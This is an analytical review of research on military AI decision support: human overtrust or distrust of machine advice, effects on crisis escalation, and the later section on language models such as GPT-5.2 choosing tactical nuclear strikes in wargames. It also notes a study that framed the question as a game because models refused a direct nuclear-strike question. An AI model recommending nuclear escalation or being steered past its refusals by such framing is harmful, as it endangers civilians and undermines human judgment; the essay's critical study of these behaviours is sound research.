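Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. They showed 135 people a series of eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. They then showed one image again without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected onto a screen, agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, having been reminded that mistakes could kill children.

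When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. In 61.9 percent of these cases, their decision about the missile went against their original identification. Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. The robot's physical presence made no difference, but people who thought it more intelligent were more likely to defer to it. In a second experiment with virtual robots, participants again reversed their identification in most disagreements.

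They still used some judgment. The published figures imply that they abandoned about 72 percent of their wrong answers and about 53 percent of their correct ones. If they had reversed both equally often, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 percent. The 58 percent is also closer to Horowitz and Kahn's 23 percent than it looks, because the 23 percent counts all rounds with advice. Counting only disagreements would raise it to roughly 46 percent.

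Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and participants did trust the robot more than its accuracy justified, since it was only guessing. But they couldn't discover this, because they never learned which answers were right. The robot had told them that it was programmed to process imagery but could make mistakes, and their average confidence in their own first answers was only 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. When two sources disagree about a yes-or-no question, it is reasonable to believe the one that seems more reliable. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was competent when it had given them no evidence of it.

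### When the evidence stays on the screen

Researchers in Australia found nearly the opposite in a study funded by the Australian Army. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play a gunner who protects a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with either a rifle or a camera, or either a gun or a phone, and could shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried labels imitating those of Athena AI, commercial software that marks objects in video, and some of these labels were wrong.

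The labels had no statistically significant effect. With clear video, 54 trainees decided correctly 78.6 percent of the time when the label was right, 78.2 percent when there was no label and 75.9 percent when the label was wrong. The researchers suspected that the objects had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the video for another 27 trainees. The labels still had no significant effect, and these trainees did best with wrong labels, at 72.2 percent. With only 27 people, that is probably chance, and the second round could easily have missed a moderate effect.

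In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer two explanations for participants' apparent under-reliance on the AI. The briefing had warned participants that labels could be wrong, and people may trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar machine. Many trainees also said that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Dobos and colleagues suggest that under-reliance may be a real and persistent problem.

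The experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because about half of the labels were wrong by design and the trainees were right to ignore them. On a question with two possible answers, a label that is wrong half the time is no more useful than a coin toss. An aid that was right nine times in ten would have been a much better test. The researchers recommend setting the reliability at 80 percent next time.

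The trainees' own judgment was not very reliable either. In the researchers' model, trainees watching clear video made the right decision 94 percent of the time when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 percent of the time when the same person held a camera, which means about two in three shot the person with the camera. The camera had an unusual shape, but there is no sign in the model that a correct label helped.

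The paper nevertheless describes the trainees as hesitant to shoot. It reports that with clear video they were right 96.1 percent of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9 percent when they should have fired. That is hard to reconcile with the trainees shooting people who had cameras. The percentages make more sense if they are grouped by what the trainees did, as the caption of the paper's chart describes them. On that reading, 96.1 percent of the decisions to hold fire were right, but only 68.9 percent of the shots were, so the trainees fired too readily.

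### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested decisions about whether to bomb a building with civilians nearby, a different task from identifying what someone is holding. The study ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in the security writer Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

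In a study that Shereshevsky (2026) describes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was especially marked when the expected harm to civilians was high. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is "a single study with clear limitations".

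This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. The sample was large and military, the interface resembled real equipment, and the decision was whether to use force. But comparing trust in humans with trust in software can't rule out that people trust both too much. If only half of the strikes proposed by each were justified, and officers approved 90 percent of the human proposals and 80 percent of the software's, they would trust the software less than they trust humans, but still far too much.

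It is also uncertain whether the Israeli participants were averse to algorithms in the strict sense, because the software's information may not have been as good as the human officers'. An officer might also reasonably prefer a source who can answer questions, which would fit with the gap disappearing when participants had more detail. The added detail may not have improved their decisions. If it only made them more comfortable with the software, they would approve more of its bad recommendations as well as more of its good ones.

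Some advice concerns values more than facts. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work with an assistant for three months in a simulated command center. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. Then, in an imaginary war, the cadets had to choose among five ways to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. After their first choice, the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers.

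About half of the cadets shifted, 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. The assistant then gave the opposite recommendation, to protect the civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets shifted again. Just over half of the 30 ended where they had started. Every cadet received advice, so some may have moved only because the researchers asked again. Still, the assistant had told them nothing new about the situation. The cadets gave a robot's opinion about whose lives to risk about as much weight as a person's.

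### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Decision | What people could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Identify an aircraft | Partly hidden features | Switched in 23% of rounds with advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | Identify an aircraft | Enough features to find the answer, in the rounds analyzed | Followed wrong AI advice in 8.3% (cadets) and 18.2% (civilians) of wrong-advice rounds |
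| Holbrook and colleagues | Identify a target from memory, then fire or withdraw | Nothing, because the symbol had gone | Reversed 58.3% of identifications when the robot disagreed |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Shoot or hold fire | The person and the object, on video | No significant effect of labels |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Approve a strike | More detail in some cases than in others | Fewer approvals for software than for human sources, until participants had more detail |

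The best explanation for most of the disagreement is how much evidence people had in front of them. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to go on and mostly deferred to the machine, while the Australians were watching the suspect and ignored the labels. Comparisons within the experiments support this. Participants in the nine-country survey switched more often in the harder rounds. In Holbrook's experiment, those who kept their first answer had an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who reversed it. Blurring the video did not measurably change the Australians' decisions, but more of them said afterward that the labels had influenced them.

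If this is right, overtrust is most likely where an officer has no independent view of the target. An infantry soldier can look at the person holding the camera, but an officer approving a strike from a list of names often cannot see the target. The Patriot crew whose display showed a Tornado jet as a missile could not see it either.

Time pressure does not fully explain why people defer to machines. Holbrook's participants deferred the most, though they could look at the final image for as long as they liked. The Australians had about 20 seconds, which some found too slow to feel urgent. In the aircraft test, the harder rounds gave people less time and hid more features, so it is unclear which change made them switch. None of these experiments isolates the effect of a deadline like the one the Vincennes and Patriot crews faced.

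The stakes probably matter too, but they may affect which advice people reject more than how much they trust machines in general. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on software when a strike would kill many civilians. Despite the warning about children, Holbrook's participants followed a robot that recommended killing about as often as it recommended against it. But they were less likely to change their minds if they had first identified the target as civilian. Both results are consistent with a reluctance to kill on a machine's advice, which would make people more skeptical of recommendations to strike than of recommendations not to.

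The mock advisers in the aircraft, drone and video experiments were also wrong about half the time, far more often than a military would tolerate in equipment it had approved. The Australians noticed this quickly and lost trust in the advice. A crew that has seen a system work well for months has no such warning, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that it would be less critical. The cadets' 8.3 percent may therefore be too optimistic a guide to their behavior after a long deployment with reliable software.

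Finally, nobody in these experiments could die or kill, and nobody had to explain a mistake to a commander. It is hard to tell whether real consequences would make people trust the machine more or less. An officer who fears blame for an unnecessary death may check more carefully, but one who fears blame for ignoring a correct warning may do whatever the system recommends. Much depends on what the organization rewards. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault, not a biased operator. The Army did much the same when it trained Patriot crews to trust the system without question.

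### Distrust and judgment

When software recommends a strike, erring toward distrust can save civilians, but often only because it leads to fewer strikes. Suppose software nominates 100 targets and 70 are genuine. An officer who distrusts machines rejects 20 of the nominations roughly at random. Of the remaining 80 strikes, about 24 hit the wrong target, compared with 30 if the officer had approved everything. The officer's distrust prevents about six mistaken strikes, but it also lets about 14 genuine targets escape, and the share of strikes that are mistaken is still 30 percent.

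A second officer also rejects 20 targets, but rejects the ones with the weakest evidence and catches 15 of the 30 mistakes. Of the 80 strikes, 15 are wrong, or about 19 percent, and only five genuine targets escape. Both officers approve 80 percent of the software's recommendations, so an experiment that recorded only approvals would show them as equally averse to algorithms.

Distrusting the software is more dangerous when it advises against shooting. A trainee who ignores a correct "camera" label shoots someone harmless, and a captain who ignores a correct "airliner" label may kill hundreds of people. But a captain who ignores a correct warning of an incoming missile could lose the ship.

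How much more often people accept right advice than wrong advice is a better measure than their overall level of trust. By the estimate above, the difference for Holbrook's participants, who had only memory to rely on, was about 19 percentage points. The public results of *Black Box Warfare* compare approval rates by source and do not show whether the Israeli personnel could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

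## Does machine advice make people more willing to escalate a crisis?

Few researchers have tested how machine advice affects decisions to widen a war, rather than decisions to hit a target. In a survey, American national security experts were less willing to use force when an AI had analyzed the intelligence. In a simulated nuclear crisis, people were more than three times as likely to launch a strike when an AI that had always been right advised them to. Both results could be true, because the survey compared AI with human analysts and the simulation compared AI with no adviser.

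### How advice could push a crisis upward

The firing threshold described earlier also applies to a first strike. Machine advice can raise a leader's estimate of how likely an enemy attack is, or lower the threshold for acting on that estimate. It can also change how long the leader has to think and which responses are available.

Machine advice might make officials more willing to escalate if it seems certain. In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, percentages alone did not make officials more willing to act. A machine's reputation might, however. In a Carnegie Endowment workshop (2024), experts worked through an imaginary crisis over Taiwan. One compared having an AI at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, since an analyst might hesitate to contradict it. Leaders who trusted the AI too much could all converge on its view.

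Feeling less responsible for a mistaken strike lowers the threshold of certainty a leader needs to order one. Suppose a leader thinks a mistaken strike would be nine times as bad as failing to stop a real attack, which puts the threshold at 90 percent. If a machine recommended the strike, the leader might feel only a third as responsible for a mistake, and the threshold would drop to 75 percent. If the leader also counted failing to stop an attack as twice as bad, because they dreaded explaining why they had ignored a correct warning, it would drop to 60 percent. A 67 percent warning would then be enough to justify a strike, although nothing about the enemy had changed. Nobody has measured the size of these shifts in real leaders. But a policy report from the Australian National University (ANU, 2025) puts the displacement of human judgment first among the complications of using AI in decisions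 to go to war, and links it to unintended escalation.

When one side speeds up, the other can feel pressure to rush too. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how a military that fights faster with AI could make its opponent fear losing a conventional war before the opponent's leaders can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. The opponent might respond by preparing to launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land, or by letting lower-ranking commanders launch without asking.

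Software also gives leaders more options. Breaking Defense (2026) describes a US Air Force experiment in which the best of several AI tools drafted tactical courses of action faster and with fewer errors than military professionals. Whether more options lead to escalation depends on what the leader would otherwise have done. A cyberattack on an enemy radar is more aggressive than waiting but less aggressive than bombing the radar, so having that option could make a president's response more or less aggressive.

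### How advice could hold a crisis back

Better warning is the most obvious benefit. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that more advanced automation could help operators tell real threats from false ones in a growing mass of data. Faster warning could also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and software cuts the time needed to confirm the launch from ten minutes to four, leaders have 26 minutes instead of 20, but they gain nothing if their staffs expect an answer six minutes sooner.

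Machine advice can also slow people down. When the organizers of the Taiwan workshop offered experts an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences, the experts immediately wanted to know more about it. AI also produces new data that someone has to weigh and authenticate. The Carnegie Endowment considers the delay a possible drawback, though one worth accepting if the extra options led to better decisions. The delay could itself help avoid escalation by giving diplomats time to work. It is dangerous mainly when leaders believe they will lose their forces if they wait.

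A machine might also compare options more calmly than a person. In Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, international experts say AI offers an unemotional perspective and could help leaders work out an opponent's motives, provided humans keep control. In a simulated conflict over Taiwan, reported in NSI's *Artificial Instinct*, the human players kept escalating while the AI tried to limit the confrontation. But although fear can make a leader strike first, it can also make a leader stop at the last moment, so calm is not always an advantage in a nuclear crisis.

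Finally, people may hold back because they distrust the machine, and this is the restraining effect with the best experimental support.

### One's own AI and the rival's AI

*Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with US national security experts on crises between states. In the experiment about their own side, the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analyzed the intelligence than when humans had.

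This is direct evidence against the idea that officials will escalate because a computer has confirmed the evidence. The participants were experts, and the study compared the computer with human analysts doing the same job. The finding also agrees with the Israeli results in *Black Box Warfare*. But here too the restraint may have come from algorithm aversion rather than good judgment, and in a real crisis the experts might have ignored a true warning.

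The restraint may not last either. The experiment appeared in October 2022, just before chatbots made AI advice familiar to most people. The experts were also reacting to a description of AI analysis rather than to a system they had worked with for a year and seen get things right.

The other experiment was about an accident in which a rival killed American troops. The experts considered the accident more deserving of retaliation if it involved an AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* explains that the experts may mostly have wanted to punish the rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions.

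AI could therefore make a government more cautious about its own intelligence but more likely to retaliate after an accident. If so, weapons that cause fewer accidents might not lead to fewer retaliations. Suppose human-operated weapons cause ten accidents, each with a 30 percent chance of provoking retaliation, for an average of three retaliations. If AI halved the number of accidents but raised the chance of retaliation to 70 percent, the average would rise to 3.5. The experiment doesn't show that the real effect is anywhere near that large, but it does mean that safety assessments should consider the chance of retaliation as well as the number of accidents.

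A government that expected this reaction would also have a reason to hide the AI's part in an accident. Decision support would make this fairly easy, because a person would have formally approved the shot. The experiment compared an AI-enabled weapon with human operators alone, so it is unclear how the experts would have judged an officer who followed a machine's bad advice.

### A false warning of nuclear attack

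An undergraduate thesis on AI in nuclear command tested what happens when people have learned to trust the machine. In each of five imaginary crises, its 113 participants saw 25 early-warning indicators. They then had 105 seconds, or about four seconds per indicator, to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike on North Korea.

One group had no AI. The other two groups also read a risk assessment, which the experimenter had written but presented as the work of a language model trained on military and nuclear material. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI's assessments were reliable all four times for one group, but for the other it once gave an absurdly high risk in a calm situation.

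The test came in the fifth crisis, when the indicators looked fairly calm but the AI reported a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first. The participants were in much the same position as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's report of an American attack was false.

| Group | Launched a nuclear strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
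| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable four times | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

The AI based its assessment on the same 25 indicators that the participants could see, so it gave them another interpretation but no new facts. Four good assessments are also weak grounds for trust, since someone tossing a coin would call four launches correctly one time in 16. The group with the reliable AI also estimated a higher risk than the group without one. Across the whole experiment, people tended to launch once their own estimate passed about 61 percent. This fits the idea that advice makes people more willing to launch by raising their estimate of the risk, though some participants may have decided to launch first and then chosen an estimate to match.

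People with the reliable AI launched much more often, but the difference comes from very few people. The percentages and the total of 113 imply that 11 of 35 people launched with the reliable AI, 3 of 34 without AI, and 4 of 44 with the AI that had failed. If four of the 11 had not launched, chance could easily explain the difference between the group with the reliable AI and the group without AI.

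Sixty-eight percent of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. They had no advisers and no milder option, such as raising the alert level. Nearly 9 percent of those without AI launched a nuclear strike on fairly calm data, which suggests that the simulation made launching too easy. Real leaders might be much more careful. But they might also be under far more stress, have trusted their system for years, and face too many indicators for anyone to check.

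A bigger problem is that no group received the same advice from a human. A 67 percent warning from a trusted general might have persuaded just as many people to launch. In that case, the experiment showed deference to advisers with good records, not automation bias in particular. Suppose 9 percent would launch without advice, 31 percent on an AI's advice and 40 percent on a general's. The thesis would then be right that AI advice can triple the number of launches, and Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg would also be right that people act less readily on AI than on human analysis.

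Seeing the AI fail once seems to have made people check the evidence again, which is encouraging. But the test was a false alarm, so we can't tell whether these people had become better judges or had simply started ignoring the AI, in which case they would also have ignored a true warning.

### Does it matter whether the AI advises or decides?

A newer pair of simulations used military and policy professionals. Christopher Whyte, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, compared crises with no AI, with AI as a decision-support tool, and with AI that had the authority to act on its own. According to the school, participants hesitated when the AI was in charge, felt less certain, and asked for more intelligence. When the AI was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis.

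Whyte's finding complicates the argument that distrust of machines limits escalation. If professionals slow down only when a machine visibly takes over, decision support may not make them more cautious. Those who behaved normally may have used the tool sensibly, or they may not have noticed how much it was shaping their choices.

He found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on cyberattacks. The VCU Wilder School reports that emergency and security professionals hesitated more, and doubted their own abilities more, when AI alone was behind an attack than when human hackers were, with or without AI help. Hesitation during an attack differs from restraint, since someone who is unsure what to do may also fail to stop the damage.

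Senior officers also want a person to stay in control. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 using a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of a hypothetical product to find out which ones matter. Each officer rated nine versions of a new military AI that the US Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent. The versions differed in nine features, including the AI's purpose, precision and autonomy, the casualties it caused, and who regulated it.

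Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). Trust was 0.09 lower when the AI was fully autonomous than when people kept some control, and 0.11 higher when its precision was at the highest level than when it was moderate. Civilian casualties had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower when the AI caused the most civilian deaths than when it caused at most two. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China, Russia or an ally also had the technology made no clear difference, which is mild evidence against the fear that officers will trust AI more because rivals are using it.

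The officers in Lushenko's study rated a technology in a war that had already begun. Lushenko did not ask them whether to start or widen a war, though he presents his results as evidence about strategic decisions. Trust in a machine can also lead to less force as well as more.

### Not knowing what AI the rival has

AI can affect a crisis even if nobody takes its advice, because each side has to guess what the other's systems will do. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two crisis games to study this. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes how they led a fictional nuclear power, Green State, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. The designers planned Purple's moves in advance to make the crisis worse in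 each of three rounds. The players received the same information, except that only some knew how far Purple had built AI into its military and government.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, ranging from quiet diplomacy to strong pressure. The average strength of the responses did not differ significantly between the groups. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the weakest signals more often, 10 times compared with 4 in the other group. Players who didn't know preferred medium-strength moves, which would test what Purple could do.

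In the third round, Purple attacked military sites in both countries, including Green's early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players who knew about Purple's AI mostly chose limited strikes that left Purple a way out. Those who didn't know chose a stronger conventional attack, which they defended as "escalating to de-escalate". This difference was statistically significant, but the two groups rated the risk that their response would lead to nuclear war similarly.

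CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilize a crisis as to destabilize it, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from 29 players. Comparing groups of about 15 can reliably detect only very large differences, of roughly one standard deviation, so the lack of a significant difference on most measures is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The players also discussed their choices within their groups, so one persuasive person could have swayed a whole group. The third-round result has the same weaknesses, although the reasoning behind it is plausible. People who don't understand an opponent's systems may probe them to learn more, and the opponent may mistake the probe for an attack.

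### Automated nuclear threats

A government could also use automation to commit itself to carrying out a threat. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether a nuclear threat is more convincing when a computer will carry it out. The idea comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and one wins by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. A leader may back down to avoid a nuclear war that would destroy their own country, but a computer would carry out the threat unless someone had programmed it not to.

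In the first of three experiments, 800 British citizens read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Half of the participants read that Putin would make the final decision himself. The others read that an AI system would launch automatically as soon as Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack.

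Participants thought nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely when the launch was automatic. They were also more willing to back down, as 20 percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11 percent when he kept the decision. But between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the test with about 1,060 citizens and with 117 members of Parliament, using milder wording that no longer stressed that the computer had the final say. All three experiments gave the theory some support, though not consistently.

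This evidence concerns commitment and has little bearing on advice. A decision-support system influences a person who can still refuse, while an automated threat works because people may be unable to stop it. Such a threat can also either calm or escalate a crisis. If it deters NATO from attacking, the crisis cools on terms that reward an invasion. If NATO attacks anyway, or a sensor makes a mistake, the system can carry out the threat without anyone being able to reconsider.

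### Which governments would take the risk?

Very few people recommend giving a computer the power to launch nuclear weapons, and leaders generally want to keep that power themselves. Horowitz argues in his 2026 article that their willingness to take risks with AI depends mainly on their second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure its submarines would survive can wait, so it has little reason to accept a fast but unreliable system. Speed is more useful to a government that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of an attack.

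Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would therefore find automation more tempting than the United States would. He attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons partly to its weakness in conventional forces, which makes it rely more on its nuclear forces. These examples fit the argument but don't test it, and he accepts that it can only be tested in the coming years.

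The Soviet system Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, suggests that a large arsenal is not enough to make leaders confident they can retaliate. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, but they would have been useless if nobody was left to order their use. Once someone activated it, Perimeter checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave an officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch. Historians disagree about whether it was ever fully in service. Perimeter might have made Soviet leaders more patient, because they no longer had to launch on a doubtful warning to be sure of retaliating.

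AI could also weaken the confidence that Horowitz's argument relies on. Better surveillance might let an enemy track mobile missile launchers or submarines, and a government that feared this might turn to faster and riskier systems. He doubts that tracking will soon be good enough, because launchers move while the attacker is passing on their location, and communicating underwater is hard. But a government that merely believed its forces were exposed would feel the same pressure.

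Horowitz expects trust in AI to change over time. In his model, people trust a new system too much at first out of enthusiasm, then too little after accidents or disappointments, and with experience they come to trust it about as much as its performance warrants. This might help explain why the experiments disagree, since people at different stages would react differently to the same advice. The model is simplified, though, and Horowitz notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through the early hype.

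### The missing experiment

No study has yet shown how machine advice affects senior commanders in a realistic crisis, compared with identical advice from a human.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, own side's AI | National security experts | AI or human analysis | Willingness to take military action |
| Nuclear-warning thesis | 113 people, mostly inexpert | Reliable AI, AI that had failed, or no AI | Nuclear launch |
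| Whyte's newer simulations | Military and policy professionals | No AI, AI as an aid, or AI in charge | Behavior in the crisis, including hesitation |
| Lushenko | War-college officers | Features of the AI | Trust |
| CSIS | 29 experienced professionals | Rival's AI known or unknown | Choice of response and perceived nuclear risk |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | British public and members of Parliament | Computer or Putin decides to launch | Belief in the threat and willingness to back down |

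Machine advice needs to be compared with human advice because human advice is not neutral either. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They argue that advisers' own leanings on the use of force affected what the country did, through their advice. Software that leans toward force might replace an adviser who leans the same way, or one who would have objected. Comparing the software with having no adviser can't distinguish these cases.

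A good experiment would give one group of commanders a recommendation from software, a second group the same recommendation in the same words from a staff officer with the same track record, and a third group no recommendation. Some of the recommendations would have to be wrong, and some would have to favor restraint. Otherwise the researchers could not tell whether commanders had become more aggressive or just more likely to follow advice.

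Finding enough commanders would be difficult. Researchers would need about 300 in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent in the share who escalate. They would need fewer if each commander played several crises with different advisers, but the commanders might then guess what the researchers were looking for.

The European Leadership Network recommends wargames with controlled variables for studying AI in nuclear decisions. But League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, write that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they reviewed had too few control runs and did not adequately measure statistical significance. They also warn that games give players a strong bias toward action that real crises lack. A control group would help separate that bias from the effect of the advice, but it could not show how often real commanders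 would act.

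## Do language models recommend escalation more readily than people?

A commander who weighs advice carefully still chooses from the options it contains. Suppose an unknown aircraft is shadowing a destroyer, and a human staff would offer three options: keep watching, jam the aircraft's radar, or fire. If software instead offers three ways of firing, a careful commander may pick the most cautious of them and still fire. The order matters too, because a commander short of time may read only the first option.

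Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, distinguishes tools that improve a commander's picture of the battlefield from tools that suggest courses of action. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril to draft operations plans and orders, is an example of the second. If the models behind such tools tend to recommend force, that tendency could affect even a commander with no automation bias.

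It is still unclear whether language models recommend escalation more readily than people do. Most experiments have no human players for comparison, and the same model's recommendations can range from restrained to reckless depending on the setup.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war.

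In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets on the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents in which the simulation randomly raised GPT-5.2's already extreme move to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight concessions on the list.

Counting by game makes nuclear use look more common than it was. The players made about 650 moves, and Payne lists 28 moves at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike that were followed by another turn. Even if both players had also made such a move on the last turn of every game, these moves would be about 11 percent of the total. Some may have been only threats, since two of the actions ranked above a tactical strike threaten an attack on cities without carrying it out.

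### What the deadline did

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Its average move rose from 78 to 200 on a scale the models couldn't see, where 80 is a full-scale conventional assault and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Claude and Gemini had already averaged about 185 without a deadline and hardly changed with one.

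That gap is too wide to attribute to chance, but the deadline wasn't the only difference. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, some of them desperate. One briefing warned that the enemy might launch within hours and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another told a leader facing overthrow that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in the least desperate of the deadline scenarios, a race for mineral deposits in which the side ahead after 15 turns took everything.

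Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. This is the best evidence that the deadline mattered, though he gives no figures. An office that tested the three models only without deadlines would have judged GPT-5.2 the most restrained, and might have used it in a crisis with only minutes to decide.

### Did the game reward escalation?

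Payne's rules favored the more aggressive player. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A threat to bomb cities also counted for much less until one side had used a smaller nuclear weapon. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. Refusing to concede may have been a sensible response to these rules, so it is weak evidence of how a model would treat a concession that could end a real crisis.

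The leaders also had assigned personalities. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable, dramatic and "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated that last phrase when explaining its tactics. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is a fair defense of his comparison between models, but it doesn't show how aggressive any of them would have been without a character to play.

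League and Dawson got a different result with looser rules. Their models led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, set their own aims and could make any move. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when that side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the game's objectives cause the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the goals and the free choice of moves, so they can't tell which difference explains the result.

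Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' escalation to their training texts instead. The classic works on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and strategists have written much less about how to tolerate defeat. The training texts alone don't explain why League and Dawson's models found ways out. Both explanations could be right if stating a goal makes a model draw more heavily on those texts.

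Even if objectives are the main cause of escalatory recommendations, this is only partly reassuring, because military plans normally start from an objective. Software that recommends restraint only when it has not been given an objective would do so mostly in tests.

Panda and Reddie also call wargames between models a "category error", because wargames exist to study human judgment. This is a strong objection to using the results of Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026) to predict how people would fight a nuclear war. It is a much weaker objection to using those results to learn how models behave before they advise anyone, which is one of the reasons Payne gives for the research.

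### One model, four answers

Advising a leader is a different task for a model than playing one. Two other studies from 2026 tested models as advisers, and their results differed sharply from each other.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and Scale AI, contains 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In each of those 76, eight models recommended one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. They recommended nuclear threats more often, between 8 and 22 percent of the time depending on the model.

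Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the final move of a contest over a resource. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win and that the opponent could not retaliate, and never mentioned civilians. GPT-5.2 launched in nearly every run, even when its side was already winning. Touchent presented the task as a game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

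| Study | Role of GPT-5.2 | Situation | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader | No deadline before turn 40 | 17% of appearances |
| Payne | Leader | Deadline after 12 to 20 turns | 100% of appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser | Five options, no score | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Adviser | Instruction to win, no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

Some rows count whole games, which offer many chances to use a weapon, and others count single answers, which offer only one. But that can't explain why the two advisory studies differ, since both counted single answers. The difference in their tasks is a better explanation, so calling GPT-5.2 cautious or escalatory means little without describing the task it was given.

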